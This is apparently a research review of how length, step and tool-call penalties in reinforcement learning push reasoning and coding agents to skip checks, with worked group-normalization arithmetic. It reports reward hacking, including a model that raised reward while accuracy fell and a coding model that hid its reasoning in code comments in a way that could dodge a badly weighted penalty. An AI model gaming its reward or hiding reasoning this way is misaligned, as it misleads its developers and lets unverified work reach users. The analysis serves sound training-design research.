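Targets can also discourage an agent from doing too little. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026), which trains models to imitate human users, compares the length of each reply with that of the real one. In one setting, replies between 60% and 140% of the real length receive no penalty. Outside that range, the penalty grows linearly to a maximum of 0.40, and it is weighted more heavily for replies that are too short. If a coding task's reference solution took 30 steps including checks, the same rule would allow 18 to 42 steps without penalty. An agent that skipped enough checks to fall below 18 steps would lose reward, although it could avoid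 this by adding useless steps.

### Correctness multiplied by tool efficiency

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More !*, introduced OTC-PO, a method for models that answer questions with the help of a search engine or a code interpreter. Instead of subtracting a penalty, they multiply the outcome reward by a measure of tool efficiency:

R = α × r_tool × S, with α = 1

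Under one penalty, a wrong answer earns 0 however few tools the model used. When training looks at one rollout per question, a correct answer earns r_tool = cos(mπ / (2m + c)), where m is the number of tool calls and c is the maximum allowed. The search experiments allowed four calls, so a correct answer earned 1 without a search, 0.87 with one, 0.71 with two, 0.59 with three and 0.50 with four.

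Under this formula, the first search increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 15% of its current value. If the model is right 80% of the time without searching, the search must raise that to more than 92%. A search that raises it to 90% lowers the expected reward from 0.80 to 0.78, even though it halves the number of wrong answers. If the model is right only 30% of the time, a rise to 35% is enough. Because the penalty multiplies the reward, the expected penalty is largest where the model already does well, much like the penalty from a discount factor.

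Wang, Qian and colleagues also tried adding the two terms, and the model learned to collect reward by making fewer calls without answering correctly. For example, suppose a model is right 30% of the time without searching and 70% of the time after four searches. Adding the terms gives 1 + 0.3 = 1.3 without searching and 0.5 + 0.7 = 1.2 with it, so the model earns more reward by not searching. Multiplying them gives 0.30 without searching and 0.35 with it, so the model earns more by searching. The multiplied version reduced tool calls by up to 68.3%.

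When training produces several rollouts per question, the method compares each one with n, the fewest calls that any correct rollout for that question has used so far. For n of at least 1, the formula simplifies to

r_tool = sin(πm / (m + n))

which is 1 when m = n, 0.87 when m is twice n, and 0.71 when m is three times n. Five extra calls cost 0.13 if the minimum is 5, and 0.015 if it is 20.

This version is weak because the minimum can come from luck. If eight rollouts guess without looking anything up, and each has a one in ten chance of being right, the chance that at least one succeeds is 57%. That success sets n to 0 for the question, and from then on every rollout that looks the answer up gets a lower reward. Wang, Qian and colleagues define the optimal number of calls as the fewest the model needs to reach a correct answer, and they call any correct rollout with more calls suboptimal.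 By this definition, a check that confirms a correct answer is always waste. But the agent didn't know the answer was correct before it checked, and the same check would have caught the nine in ten guesses that were wrong.

The same hindsight affects how researchers measure efficiency. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhu and Li, 2025) describes a metric called outcome efficiency, the share of a response's tokens used by the time the model first reaches the correct answer. Any verification after that point lowers the score, so a model that stops checking looks more efficient even if its answers are less reliable.

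### Charging single turns

All of these penalties reduce the score of a whole rollout. *Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon* (Ruan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) instead penalizes single turns of a coding agent. One term reaches −0.5 when the agent's response exceeds 2,048 tokens. The other is −0.5 when the agent takes an invalid action or the environment reports one of a designated set of errors. The method adds the two terms and limits the sum to between −0.25 and 0.25, so a long response that also causes an error is penalized no more than a long response alone. It then adds the limited sum to the advantage of every token the agent wrote in that turn.

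The five-step test probably incurs no penalty here, because its 300-token responses are far below the limit and the formula doesn't count turns. The error term is more of a concern, because many checks work by provoking an error. A script that reproduces a bug is supposed to fail while the bug is there. If the designated errors include that failure, the penalty applies to the turn that confirmed the bug. A developer who uses such a term has to separate mistakes in the agent's tool calls from failures in the code it was testing. Ruan and colleagues compared versions with and without the penalties by their success rate in training, which doesn't measure checking.

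### Composer 2's falling price

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), published in March, describes the penalty behind a commercial coding agent. Cursor makes a code editor, and Composer 2 is the model it trained to work inside it. The penalty is

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

where x measures the effort in a rollout, and k and q set the shape of the curve. The price of the next small amount of effort is (1 + kx)^(−q). It is 1 at the start of the rollout and falls as x grows. If q were 0, the price would stay at 1 throughout, as in the linear formula. A larger q makes it fall more steeply, and a larger k makes it fall sooner.

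With k = 1 and q = 0.5, chosen here for illustration, the formula becomes C(x) = 2(√(1 + x) − 1). The penalty is 2 after 3 units of effort and 4 after 8, so these five units add 2.0 to the penalty. It is 18 after 99 units and about 18.49 after 104, so five units at that point add about 0.49, a quarter as much.

Cursor wants the model to be quick on easy requests and to think longer on hard ones. It argues that users notice each extra bit of effort more when a task takes a few tool calls than when it takes hundreds. This is a reasonable description of users' patience, and it partly fits the break-even formula, because an agent is probably wrong less often on short tasks.

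A short task can still be dangerous. One command can delete a database, overwrite a shared branch of code or send a message to every customer. The harm from an error doesn't depend on how many steps came before it. Checking which database a deletion command will act on happens early in a short rollout, where the curve penalizes it most.

The curve also penalizes the waste that builds up in long rollouts only lightly. Hu and colleagues recorded 22 test runs on an unchanged repair. If each run counts as one unit and the first comes after 3 units, the first run adds 0.47 to the penalty and the last adds 0.20. The first run is penalized more than twice as much as the last, even though it is the most likely to reveal something.

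*Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) uses an earlier formula with a similar shape. It adds a bonus of α/L^γ to its reward for mathematical reasoning, where L is the length of the answer. If L counted steps instead, with α = 1 and γ = 0.5, going from 5 steps to 10 would reduce the bonus by 0.131, and going from 50 to 55 would reduce it by 0.007.

The table compares how much reward an agent loses by running the five-step test on a task that takes 3 steps without it and on one that takes 30. Composer 2's curve is scaled so that the test lowers the reward by 0.05 on the short task. For the penalty relative to other correct answers, lengths have a standard deviation of a third of the average, and the rollout without the test has average length. For correctness times efficiency, the fewest calls in any correct rollout are 3 on the short task and 30 on the long one.

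| Penalty | Price on the short task | Price on the long task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 per step | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Free to 10 steps, then 1/30 each | 0 | 0.17 |
| Free to 10 steps, then 1/70 each | 0 | 0.07 |
| Free to 20 calls, then 0.02 each, at most 0.3 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Relative to other correct answers, α = 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Correctness times tool efficiency | 0.24 | 0.007 |
| Composer 2's curve, k = 1 and q = 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

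Free allowances protect checks on short tasks but penalize them on long ones, whereas the last three formulas penalize checks more heavily on short tasks. If success earns a reward of 1, the test adds about 0.04 to the expected reward, so an agent under any of these three formulas would skip it on the short task and run it on the long one. A developer whose agent handles many brief but irreversible operations therefore has good reason to prefer a free allowance.

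### What the penalty counts

The effort x in Composer 2's penalty is a weighted sum of six quantities: thinking tokens, tokens in tool calls, tokens in tool outputs, tokens in the final message, the number of tool calls and the number of turns. The choice of quantities and weights matters as much as the shape of the penalty curve, because the agent can lower its penalty by doing less work or by doing the same work in a form that adds less to x.

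Counting turns favours parallel tool calls, where the agent requests several things at once. Cursor reports that its length penalties enabled the model to learn this. If each call and each turn added 0.5 to x, reading five files in five turns would add 5, and reading them in one turn would add 3. When the readings are independent, the agent loses nothing and the user waits less. But the agent has to choose all five files before it sees any results, so it can't stop early if the first one answers the question, or use one result to choose the next check.

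A penalty that counts the tokens in tool outputs lowers the reward more for a long test log than for a short one. This gives the agent a reason to request only the relevant lines, which is usually sensible, but also to cut lines it needs, such as those showing the cause of a test failure.

The penalty that Golubev and colleagues used depends only on the number of steps. Their interface accepts one command per response, so the agent can't make parallel calls. It can still join several shell commands into one, for example to run its own script and the existing tests together, and a check added this way doesn't increase the penalty. Longer reasoning within a step doesn't increase it either.

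OTC-PO counts only tool calls, so the model can replace them with more of its own reasoning. Wang, Qian and colleagues intend this, because they regard heavy tool use as a substitute for thinking. It makes sense for arithmetic that the model can do by itself, but it can defeat the purpose of a check, because an agent that only reasons about what a file probably contains hasn't verified it.

A penalty that counts only some actions can also favour checks. In RetroAgent, Zhu and colleagues apply the main penalty to calls to the prediction model, the resource-intensive part of the search. The agent can look at the routes it has already explored, or check whether a chemical is available, without adding to the count. The environment ends a rollout after several turns without progress, so the agent can't keep checking indefinitely.

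Cursor also observed two unwanted habits in training. The model began to leave long chains of thought in code comments, and at times it stopped using any tool but the terminal. Cursor gives these as examples of behaviour its staff found by monitoring the model, and says it occasionally adds rewards to correct such behaviour. It doesn't attribute either habit to the length penalty, but both would be natural ways to reduce a badly weighted one. If thinking tokens had a high weight and tokens in tool calls a low one, reasoning inside a comment would incur a smaller penalty than reasoning in the usual place. One terminal command can likewise replace several separate tool calls.

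## How training turns a small charge into a skipped check

Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for success and loses 0.001 per step. A five-step test then lowers its reward by 0.005, so by the break-even formula the test is worth running if it turns just one failure in 200 into a success. But that formula uses rewards, while training updates the model using advantages. Many training methods rescale rewards when they compute advantages, and this can turn a difference of 0.005 into a strong signal against testing.

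### From rewards to advantages

The best-known rescaling is group normalization, which takes each reward, including any step, token or tool-call penalty, subtracts the group's mean and divides by the group's standard deviation. It comes from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a training method that DeepSeek researchers published in 2024.

Suppose eight rollouts all repair the Django bug. Six run tests and take 30 steps, and two skip the tests and take 25. With a reward of 1 for success and a penalty of 0.001 per step, the tested rollouts earn 0.970 and the untested ones 0.975. The mean is 0.97125, so the tested rollouts are 0.00125 below it and the untested ones 0.00375 above it. Dividing these differences by the standard deviation, about 0.00217, gives the tested rollouts an advantage of −0.58 and the untested ones +1.73. A group with six failures, two successes and no penalty would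 produce the same advantages, so the update discourages testing as strongly as it would normally discourage failure.

Shrinking the penalty doesn't help when every rollout in a group is correct and the rollouts differ only in how many penalized calls they make. The differences in reward and their standard deviation shrink by the same factor, so the advantages stay the same, and a penalty of 0.05 per call has the same effect as one of 0.5. *When Should a VLM Look?* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves this for agents that answer questions about images by zooming in.

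Without the penalty, the eight rewards would be equal and the group would have no effect on the model. With it, all the differences in reward come from the penalty, and dividing by the standard deviation scales them up to the same range as in any other group. If one tested rollout fails, the standard deviation is about 0.32, and the same five steps make a difference of only 0.016 in advantage, compared with 2.31 when every rollout succeeds. The amplification is therefore strongest on tasks that the agent almost always completes.

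Dividing by the group's standard deviation does little harm when rewards are only 0 or 1. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) shows that, in groups of eight, the division then stays within a factor of 1.51 of multiplying by a constant. No such limit applies to fractional rewards, and a penalty on steps, tokens or tool calls makes rewards fractional. The paper trains a recommendation model on the opinions of up to 40 people, and an item that one person named could receive the same advantage as an item that all 40 named. One run with these rewards diverged, but another model trained normally after a change that controlled length, so the paper calls this a worst case rather than a typical outcome.

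### How unreliable skipping can become

We can also use the example to illustrate how often untested repairs would have to fail before training stopped favouring them, though the result is not a forecast for any real agent. We assume that tested repairs always succeed, that each untested repair fails independently with probability f, and that a failed rollout scores 0. Each group still contains six tested rollouts and two untested ones.

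| Untested rollouts that fail | Probability | Average advantage of the two, with division | Without division |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1 − f)² | +1.73 | +0.004 |
| One | 2f(1 − f) | −1.13 | −0.36 |
| Both | f² | −1.73 | −0.73 |

Weighting each row by its probability gives the average effect on skipping. With the division, this average is zero when f is about 0.35, so training reinforces skipping whenever skipping fails less than about 35% of the time. Without the division, the limit is 0.005/0.975, or about 0.5%. At a failure rate of 2%, an untested rollout earns 0.956 on average and a tested one earns 0.970. Testing is therefore the better policy by the developer's reward, but with the division, the average advantage of skipping is still +1.62.

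This happens because the division multiplies reward differences by about 460 when every rollout in a group succeeds, but by only about 3 when one fails. Relative to its size in reward, a saving of five steps therefore counts about 150 times as much as the failure it may cause.

The 35% limit on failures depends on how many rollouts in the group skip the tests. It is 50% if only one in eight skips them, about 25% if four do, and about 22% if six do. The limit falls as skipping spreads, but it stays far above 0.5%. If tested repairs sometimes failed too, more groups would contain a failure and the amplification would be weaker.

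Some developers drop groups that provide no training signal. Dropping every group in which all rollouts succeeded would remove the first row of the table and leave the other two, which both discourage skipping. But a filter that drops only groups with identical rewards would keep the group in the example, because the penalty makes its rewards differ.

Many implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) uses 10⁻⁶, which would change the advantages in the example by less than 0.1%. Peng, Liu and colleagues set a minimum of 0.15 for the standard deviation of their success rewards. Applying that minimum to the total reward in the example would cut the advantage of skipping in an all-success group from +1.73 to +0.025, and the limit from 35% to about 1.1%.

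Clipping, another common safeguard, limits the incentive to change an action's probability too far in response to one batch. It can slow the loss of testing, but it doesn't change the advantages. It also has no effect on the first update on each batch, because the probabilities haven't moved yet.

### Failures that most groups don't contain

At a failure rate of 2%, both untested rollouts succeed in 0.98² ≈ 96% of groups, and those groups contain no evidence that skipping was risky. Over 100 groups, the untested rollouts' advantages sum to about +333 in the groups without a failure and −9 in the rest. Without dividing by the group's standard deviation, the totals are about +0.7 and −2.9, so the few failures outweigh the many small savings.

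Even then, training has to run long enough to encounter the failures. If failures occur at a rate of 2%, about one group in 25 contains one, and at 0.1%, about one in 500 does. The hidden tests also have to detect the failure; otherwise, the broken repair gets full reward.

Larger groups help only a little. With 16 rollouts, four of them untested, 92% of groups would still contain no failure. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) found a similar limit in training that rewards models for abstaining when they are not confident enough. Doubling the group from 8 to 16 answers roughly doubled the computation needed to generate them. But on one set of questions, groups containing all three reward values still quickly disappeared, and later groups mostly contained a single value. On a set of maths problems, more mixed groups survived, but models with different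 confidence targets still abstained about equally often.

Comparing rewards within a group also makes a lost check hard to recover. *Look Closer, Look Back, or Wait for Agentic Streaming Video Understanding* (2026) analyses an agent that can answer a question about a video at once or first zoom in, recall earlier footage or wait. If no tool improves accuracy enough to offset its penalty, answering directly has the highest expected reward. While direct answers are rare, the best tool can still score above the group's average. As direct answers become more common, they raise that average until every tool has a negative expected advantage.

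Once all eight rollouts skip the tests, training has no rollout that runs them to reinforce. If one fails, the update discourages that rollout and encourages the other seven, which also skipped the tests. *CARE-PO* (2026), a method for controlling tool calls, deals with this by adding a stored rollout of the same task to every group. If most of the new rollouts fail, the stored one scores above average and training makes its actions more likely. If it scores below average, the method sets its advantage to zero, so the agent isn't penalized for actions it didn't choose. This could preserve a check only if the stored rollout contains one.

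### What training runs show

Controlled experiments confirm that the division can change what a model learns. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) predicts the balance between two answers that training should settle on when the reward includes a bonus for diversity. The division shifts this balance by up to 0.19, and trained models with nine billion parameters came within 0.01 of the prediction. In *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains agents to forecast events, the division made probability estimates steadily worse and too extreme, while the accuracy of the top answer stayed about the same.

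*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) gives the example of one group with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 and another with rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. The first group covers a much wider range of quality, but the division can give both groups similar advantages. In the paper's test, training improved faster without the division.

The division can also help. It gives extra weight to tasks where nearly every rollout succeeds or nearly every one fails, which may be useful when rewards only distinguish right from wrong. *Learning to Correct* (2026) found that the division made training on mazes more efficient for all three methods compared. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model on school maths for 80 steps, and four normalization choices ended within four percentage points of each other. None of these experiments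 counted how many checks the models made.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested small length terms more directly in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*. They trained a small reasoning model on mathematics with a bonus of up to 0.3 for short correct answers, and in some runs added a second length term for wrong answers. Even at a weight of 0.01, the run with the second term collapsed, with accuracy falling from 88.8% to 65.8% and the average response shrinking from 5,553 tokens to 901. Lee and colleagues attribute the collapse to group normalization and conclude that penalizing the length of wrong answers makes collapse almost inevitable.

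The experiment is less conclusive than that. Of the two runs with no length term for wrong answers, one also collapsed, to 59.6%, and the other ended at 84.4%, so chance differences between runs can be as large as the effect Lee and colleagues describe. Their printed formula also gives longer wrong answers a higher reward, whereas their explanation assumes these answers lose more. They also argue that advantages can grow without limit as lengths converge. The amplification of each token of difference does grow without limit, but an advantage in a group of 16 can't exceed about 3.9.

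A weaker penalty usually has a weaker effect over a whole training run, because many groups contain both successes and failures. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) varied the strength of a length penalty while keeping the division, and got models whose average answer lengths varied widely. Accuracy often peaked at an intermediate length. On one set of competition problems, a four-billion-parameter model reached 24.7% with a penalty, using about 6,600 tokens per answer, compared with 19.5% and more than 12,000 tokens without one. Amplified penalties therefore don't always do damage, but these results don't show how much checking the models did, only their length and accuracy.

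### Separating length from success

Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, identify two other problems with length penalties. They start from a reward of 1 − γL for a correct answer of length L, and 0 for a wrong one. If n of G answers are correct and have an average length of L̄, subtracting the group's mean gives a correct answer the advantage

A = (1 − n/G) − γ(L − (n/G)L̄)

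The formula compares each correct answer's length L with (n/G)L̄ rather than L̄, so if half the answers are correct, each is compared with half the average length. Peng, Ouyang and colleagues call this dilution of the length baseline and argue that it penalizes correct answers too heavily, especially on hard problems where few answers are correct.

The diluted baseline reduces the advantage of every correct answer equally, so the gap between a long correct answer and a short one doesn't change. A correct answer of average length has an advantage of (1 − n/G)(1 − γL̄), which is positive whenever some answers are wrong and the penalty is below 1. Dilution therefore reinforces correct answers less without adding pressure to be brief. One of their own experiments fits this reading. When they compared lengths across the whole group again, the model's answers on a standard maths benchmark were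 3,973 tokens long instead of 3,248.

The other problem is that a fixed penalty per token doesn't adjust for difficulty. Hard problems often need long answers, so the penalty takes away the most reward where extra reasoning is most useful. On easy problems, the same penalty may be too small to remove padding.

Their solution is to calculate two separate advantages and combine them:

A = A_acc − β × A_len

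A_acc is the answer's correctness score minus the average score of the other answers. A_len applies only to correct answers. It compares each one's length with the lengths of the other correct answers, after a logistic function limits the effect of extreme lengths. The method then multiplies A_len by the share of answers that are correct, so the penalty almost disappears on problems the model rarely solves.

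With this method, a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 68.5% accuracy on four maths benchmarks and used 4,908 tokens per answer. Training without a length penalty gave 68.1% with 6,061 tokens, and a plain linear penalty gave 64.6% with 4,747. Removing the adjustment for difficulty lowered accuracy on the hardest benchmark from 26.5% to 21.9%.

With β at 0.2, the lowest value in the paper's sensitivity test, the advantage of skipping in the eight Django rollouts falls from +1.73 to about +0.08. Repeating the earlier calculation gives a limit of about 9%, much better than 35% but still far above 0.5%. The limit stays high because the method divides each difference in length by the standard deviation of the lengths, so saving five steps can count as much as saving 500. The adjustment for difficulty doesn't help either, because all eight rollouts succeed and the penalty applies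 in full.

Peng, Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that too large a β might still make the model skip necessary verification on extremely hard problems. For an agent, the greater danger may be on easy tasks, where the penalty is highest and failures are too rare to appear in most groups. Their experiments measured accuracy and length but did not measure verification.

Normalizing the success reward and the penalty term separately isn't enough by itself. *GDPO* (2026) normalizes each kind of reward within the group before adding the results. In the Django group, the success rewards are identical, so they contribute nothing, while the penalty term is again −0.58 and +1.73. A developer would have to give the penalty term a small weight after normalization.

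### Keeping the size of the difference

A simpler remedy is to subtract a mean without dividing, as SWE-Master does when it compares each rollout with the average of the others. *Long-MDR* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same method to train a research agent that searches the web and inspects images over up to 75 tool turns. Two rollouts with rewards of 0.80 and 0.30 get advantages of +0.50 and −0.50, and two whose rewards differ by 0.02 get +0.02 and −0.02. *Long-MDR* omits the division because of noise in the grading, a reason unrelated to checks. A language model grades the answers, its scores vary slightly when it regrades the same answer, and dividing would amplify that variation.

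In the Django group, this method gives the untested rollouts about +0.004 and the tested ones −0.001. An untested repair that fails while the other seven rollouts succeed gets −0.97, so a rare failure still counts, as it should, far more than the gap between tested and untested rollouts.

Long-MDR also has no general penalty per turn. It subtracts 0.10 for certain kinds of waste, such as repeating a search, and the same amount when a rollout fails after fewer than three tool calls. The average number of tool calls rose from 14.3 to 21.7 during training, while the number of turns allowed rose from 25 to 75. Tang and colleagues didn't compare this with training that kept the division, so we can't tell whether mean-only advantages caused the rise. The count also doesn't separate checks from other calls.

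Peng, Liu and colleagues combine the two approaches. They divide the success part of the reward by its standard deviation, but only subtract the mean from the penalty part. With a penalty of 0.05 per call, one more penalized call lowers the advantage by exactly 0.05, regardless of what the other rollouts in the group did. When no rollout in the group is correct, they ignore the penalty part.

Mean-only advantages don't fully solve the problem of scale. Developers commonly train models with Adam, an optimizer that scales each update relative to the recent size of the gradients. If almost every rollout succeeds for a long time, small differences in penalties produce most of the gradient, and Adam can enlarge their effect. But the proportions between groups remain correct, so when a failure occurs, it still counts far more than a few saved steps.

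A developer can instead shrink the penalty until no correct rollout has a negative advantage. *SmartThinker* (2026) derives the largest penalty that meets this condition. It is proportional to the share of wrong answers in the group, so it is zero when every answer is correct. This would protect the tested Django rollouts, but it would leave waste unpenalized in groups where every rollout succeeds. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) considers the condition too strict for groups in which most answers are correct. Advantages within a group add up to zero, so if nearly all the answers are correct, some of the longer ones will probably fall below the mean.

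### Tool use can collapse without a penalty

Agents can also lose their ability to use tools when nobody penalizes steps. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) studies training with a reward only for the final answer. In one run, a three-billion-parameter model learned to solve maths problems by running code. Its accuracy rose at first, then fell below that of a model trained without tools. It kept calling the tool about as often, but fewer of its calls ran successfully.

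The paper attributes the decline to applying a rollout's advantage to everything in it. Suppose three of four rollouts are correct, and each has two turns and 50 tool-call tokens in total. The fourth is wrong and has six turns and 300 tool-call tokens. The paper's method counts each rollout's reward once per turn when it normalizes, which gives the correct rollouts an advantage of +1 and the wrong one −1. Training then encourages 150 tool-call tokens and discourages 300, although most rollouts were correct. In general, the sum of the advantages over all tool-call tokens is negative whenever wrong rollouts contain more tool-call tokens per turn than correct ones.

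Two further effects make this worse. Averaging the update over tokens gives long rollouts more weight. In 73.6% of batches, this turned a positive total for tool calls into a negative one. Agents also tend to retry failed calls. If the rollout still ends in a wrong answer, training discourages the retry along with the original mistake, even if the retry worked.

The proposed remedy, TACA, raises the advantages of tool-call tokens when their average for a task is negative. It also compares the rewards of rollouts with and without tools, and retrains the model on calls from earlier correct rollouts. Average accuracy over six maths benchmarks rose from 28.6% to 33.2% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 39.9% to 43.5% for a 3-billion-parameter model. Without the advantage correction, the smaller model's average was 3.0 percentage points lower. This supports the diagnosis, although the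 paper gives no count of how many calls were checks.

This cause is separate from penalties on steps, tokens or tool calls, because the reward contained none. Removing a penalty wouldn't fix it, and adding one could make it worse by lowering the reward of correct rollouts that use more tools. Since checking can fall without a penalty, a fall during training doesn't show that a penalty caused it. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) reports that test runs per rollout fell by 45% while a coding agent trained with GRPO, but doesn't establish why. To attribute such a fall to a penalty, a developer needs to compare the run with an otherwise identical one that has no penalty.

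## What models drop when reasoning or searches are charged

Reasoning models show most directly what a length penalty removes, because they write out their checks as text that another model can read and label. Search agents show the effect of penalizing each lookup, although researchers have mostly measured their accuracy and number of searches.

### Backtracking, verification and what the shares hide

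*Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduced a family of rewards called LASER. A correct answer scores 1, plus a bonus of 0.5 if it is no longer than a target length, and a wrong answer scores −0.5. Checking a correct answer therefore lowers the reward only if it pushes the response past the target. In a variant called LASER-DE, harder questions get longer targets, and a wrong answer scores 0 instead of −0.5 if it runs past its target. This gives a model that can't find the answer a reason to keep trying.

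The team used this variant to train a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and tracked its behaviour on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition. The model answered each problem 16 times. GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, then listed the useful behaviours it found in each answer, with an example of each. Its instructions define verification as systematically checking intermediate results or steps, and backtracking as explicitly revising an approach after finding an error or a dead end.

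During training, backtracking fell from over 30% of labelled behaviours to just above 10%, while the share of verification stayed about the same. The average answer shrank from 15,956 tokens to 5,263, and accuracy rose from 28.9% to 31.5%. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model kept its core reasoning and lost unnecessary backtracking.

But a stable share of a much shorter text can mean far fewer checks. Suppose an original answer contains 30 labelled behaviours, six of them verifications, and the shorter answer is a third as long. At the same number of behaviours per token, the shorter answer contains about ten behaviours, and the same 20% share leaves two verifications. The number would stay at six only if behaviours became three times as dense. Liu and colleagues report only shares, so we can't tell which happened. The labelling instructions also don't require a count of each behaviour,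 so an answer that verifies one step and an answer that verifies ten could get the same list of labels.

The shares also have to add up to 100%. If backtracking lost about 20 percentage points and the other main behaviours hardly changed, most of those points must have gone to the rarer labels that GPT-4.1 mini added itself, such as "Creative Analogy and Abstraction". Some of these labels overlap, so the shares depend partly on the labeller's choice of words.

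A simpler measure than backtracking also fell. Liu and colleagues counted seven expressions that often signal second thoughts, including "wait", "recheck" and "try again". These became less frequent per token as answers got shorter, so the number per answer fell even faster than the length. Their frequency later recovered somewhat while answers stayed short. The count is a rough measure of checking because the list also includes "however" and "alternatively", which don't always introduce a check.

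Backtracking is a model's response to noticing a problem, not a check in itself. It can therefore become rarer because the model makes fewer mistakes, raises fewer false alarms or misses more errors. Because accuracy rose, missed errors are unlikely to explain most of the decline.

Two examples from the paper contain very different kinds of checks. Asked for the distance between two points, the original model reached the right answer, then repeated each subtraction, derived the same formula again from Pythagoras's theorem, and considered whether the order of subtraction mattered. It used 2,145 tokens, while the trained model gave the same answer in 550. Most of the difference was repetition, which had little chance of revealing an error. In a harder problem about an infinite sum, the original model derived a formula and then set out to test it by adding up a few terms, which could catch an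 algebra mistake that rereading would miss. The labelling instructions count both kinds as verification, so a stable share of verification doesn't show whether the trained model kept the useful kind.

### Where accuracy falls

The same paper compares LASER with two other methods. The first is Arora and Zanette's relative penalty, which compares each correct answer's length with that of the other correct answers and whose strength is set by α. It lowered accuracy most on easy questions. The second is truncation, which cuts answers off at a length limit during training and counts them as wrong. This lowered accuracy most on hard questions. The table gives results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME and on MATH500, a set of mostly easier problems.

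| Training | MATH500 accuracy | MATH500 tokens | AIME accuracy | AIME tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.9% | 5,042 | 28.9% | 15,956 |
| Relative penalty, α = 0.05 | 74.4% | 1,193 | 30.2% | 4,839 |
| Relative penalty, α = 0.1 | 77.0% | 1,228 | 29.0% | 6,301 |
| Relative penalty, α = 0.2 | 78.1% | 1,135 | 28.1% | 5,628 |
| Relative penalty, α = 0.4 | 74.6% | 1,069 | 25.0% | 4,747 |
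| Truncation at 4,096 tokens | 77.7% | 1,054 | 19.2% | 2,481 |
| LASER, target of 4,096 tokens | 83.9% | 1,914 | 31.0% | 5,915 |

The weakest relative penalty lowered accuracy on MATH500 by 9.5 points, about as much as a penalty eight times as strong. The likely reason is group normalization, which Liu and colleagues also use. It cancels the penalty's strength when every answer in a group is correct, which happens most often on easy questions. On AIME, where the model usually fails, accuracy hardly changed until α reached 0.4. Each row comes from a single training run, so small differences between rows may be noise, but all four runs with the relative penalty lost at least 5.8 points on MATH500.

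Liu and colleagues attribute the loss to reward hacking, where the model collects reward in a way the developer didn't intend. With the relative penalty, accuracy on the training questions fell at first while total reward rose. LASER's bonus is also group-normalized, but it stops rewarding brevity once all the correct answers are below the target. A further check then doesn't lower the reward, which may be why accuracy on MATH500 held up.

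Truncation hurt the model most on hard problems, because a long correct answer gets the same reward as a wrong one. Before training, over 75% of the model's AIME answers were longer than 8,192 tokens, compared with 15% on MATH500.

Larger models showed a similar difference between methods. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the relative penalty at α = 0.2 lowered average accuracy on four benchmarks from 73.3% to 68.5% and cut answers from 8,213 tokens to 2,273. A version of LASER with adaptive targets raised accuracy to 75.4% and cut answers to 3,315 tokens. At 32 billion parameters, LASER-DE lowered accuracy by 1.1 points and cut length by 38%. The counts of backtracking and verification cover only the smallest model.

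### When reasoning costs more than it earns

A penalty can also be so high that a model earns more reward by reasoning less, even if it gets more answers wrong. In *Selective Latent Thinking*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-1B, a one-billion-parameter model from Meta. The model received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and lost 0.005 for every token, whether the answer was right or wrong. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the average answer shrank from 78.4 tokens to 29.4 within 50 training steps, and accuracy fell from 53.9% to 35.6%.

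This training raised the model's expected reward from 0.147 (0.539 − 0.005 × 78.4) to 0.209 (0.356 − 0.005 × 29.4). Using 49 fewer tokens per question reduced the penalty by 0.245 and the chance of success by only 0.183.

Xie and colleagues also fine-tuned a version of the model to answer without reasoning, and it got 21.2% of GSM8K right. The original reasoning therefore raised the chance of success by 0.327 but incurred a penalty of 0.392 at 0.005 per token, so the whole chain would break even at about 0.0042 per token. At 0.005, a model that didn't reason would get an average reward of about 0.212, ignoring the penalty on the answer's tokens. The trained model's reward at step 50 was almost exactly the same.

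The same calculation gives more mixed results on three related benchmarks: SVAMP and MultiArith, which have simpler word problems, and GSM-Hard, which has problems with larger numbers.

| Benchmark | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy before and after | Expected reward at the start | At step 30 | At step 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 21.2% | 53.9% → 35.6% | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| GSM-Hard | 5.0% | 15.3% → 8.1% | −0.33 | −0.18 | −0.12 |
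| SVAMP | 43.7% | 64.3% → 54.3% | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| MultiArith | 41.7% | 97.8% → 83.9% | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.75 |

On GSM-Hard, the expected reward rose mainly because the model's failed attempts became shorter. On MultiArith, reasoning added 0.56 to the chance of success and incurred a penalty of only 0.21, yet the model shortened it anyway, and by step 50 its expected reward was lower than at the start. The model may have learned to shorten its reasoning on problems where doing so increased the reward, then done the same here. Group normalization may also have contributed.

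This experiment measured accuracy and length, and it is probably weak evidence about checking. An answer of 78 tokens has room for only a few calculations, so the model most likely dropped steps it needed to reach the answer. The penalty was also extreme for such short answers, since a 200-token answer would lose the whole reward for success. At 0.0003 per token, the rate Aggarwal and Welleck used for missing a target length, the penalty for the original 78 tokens would have been about 0.02.

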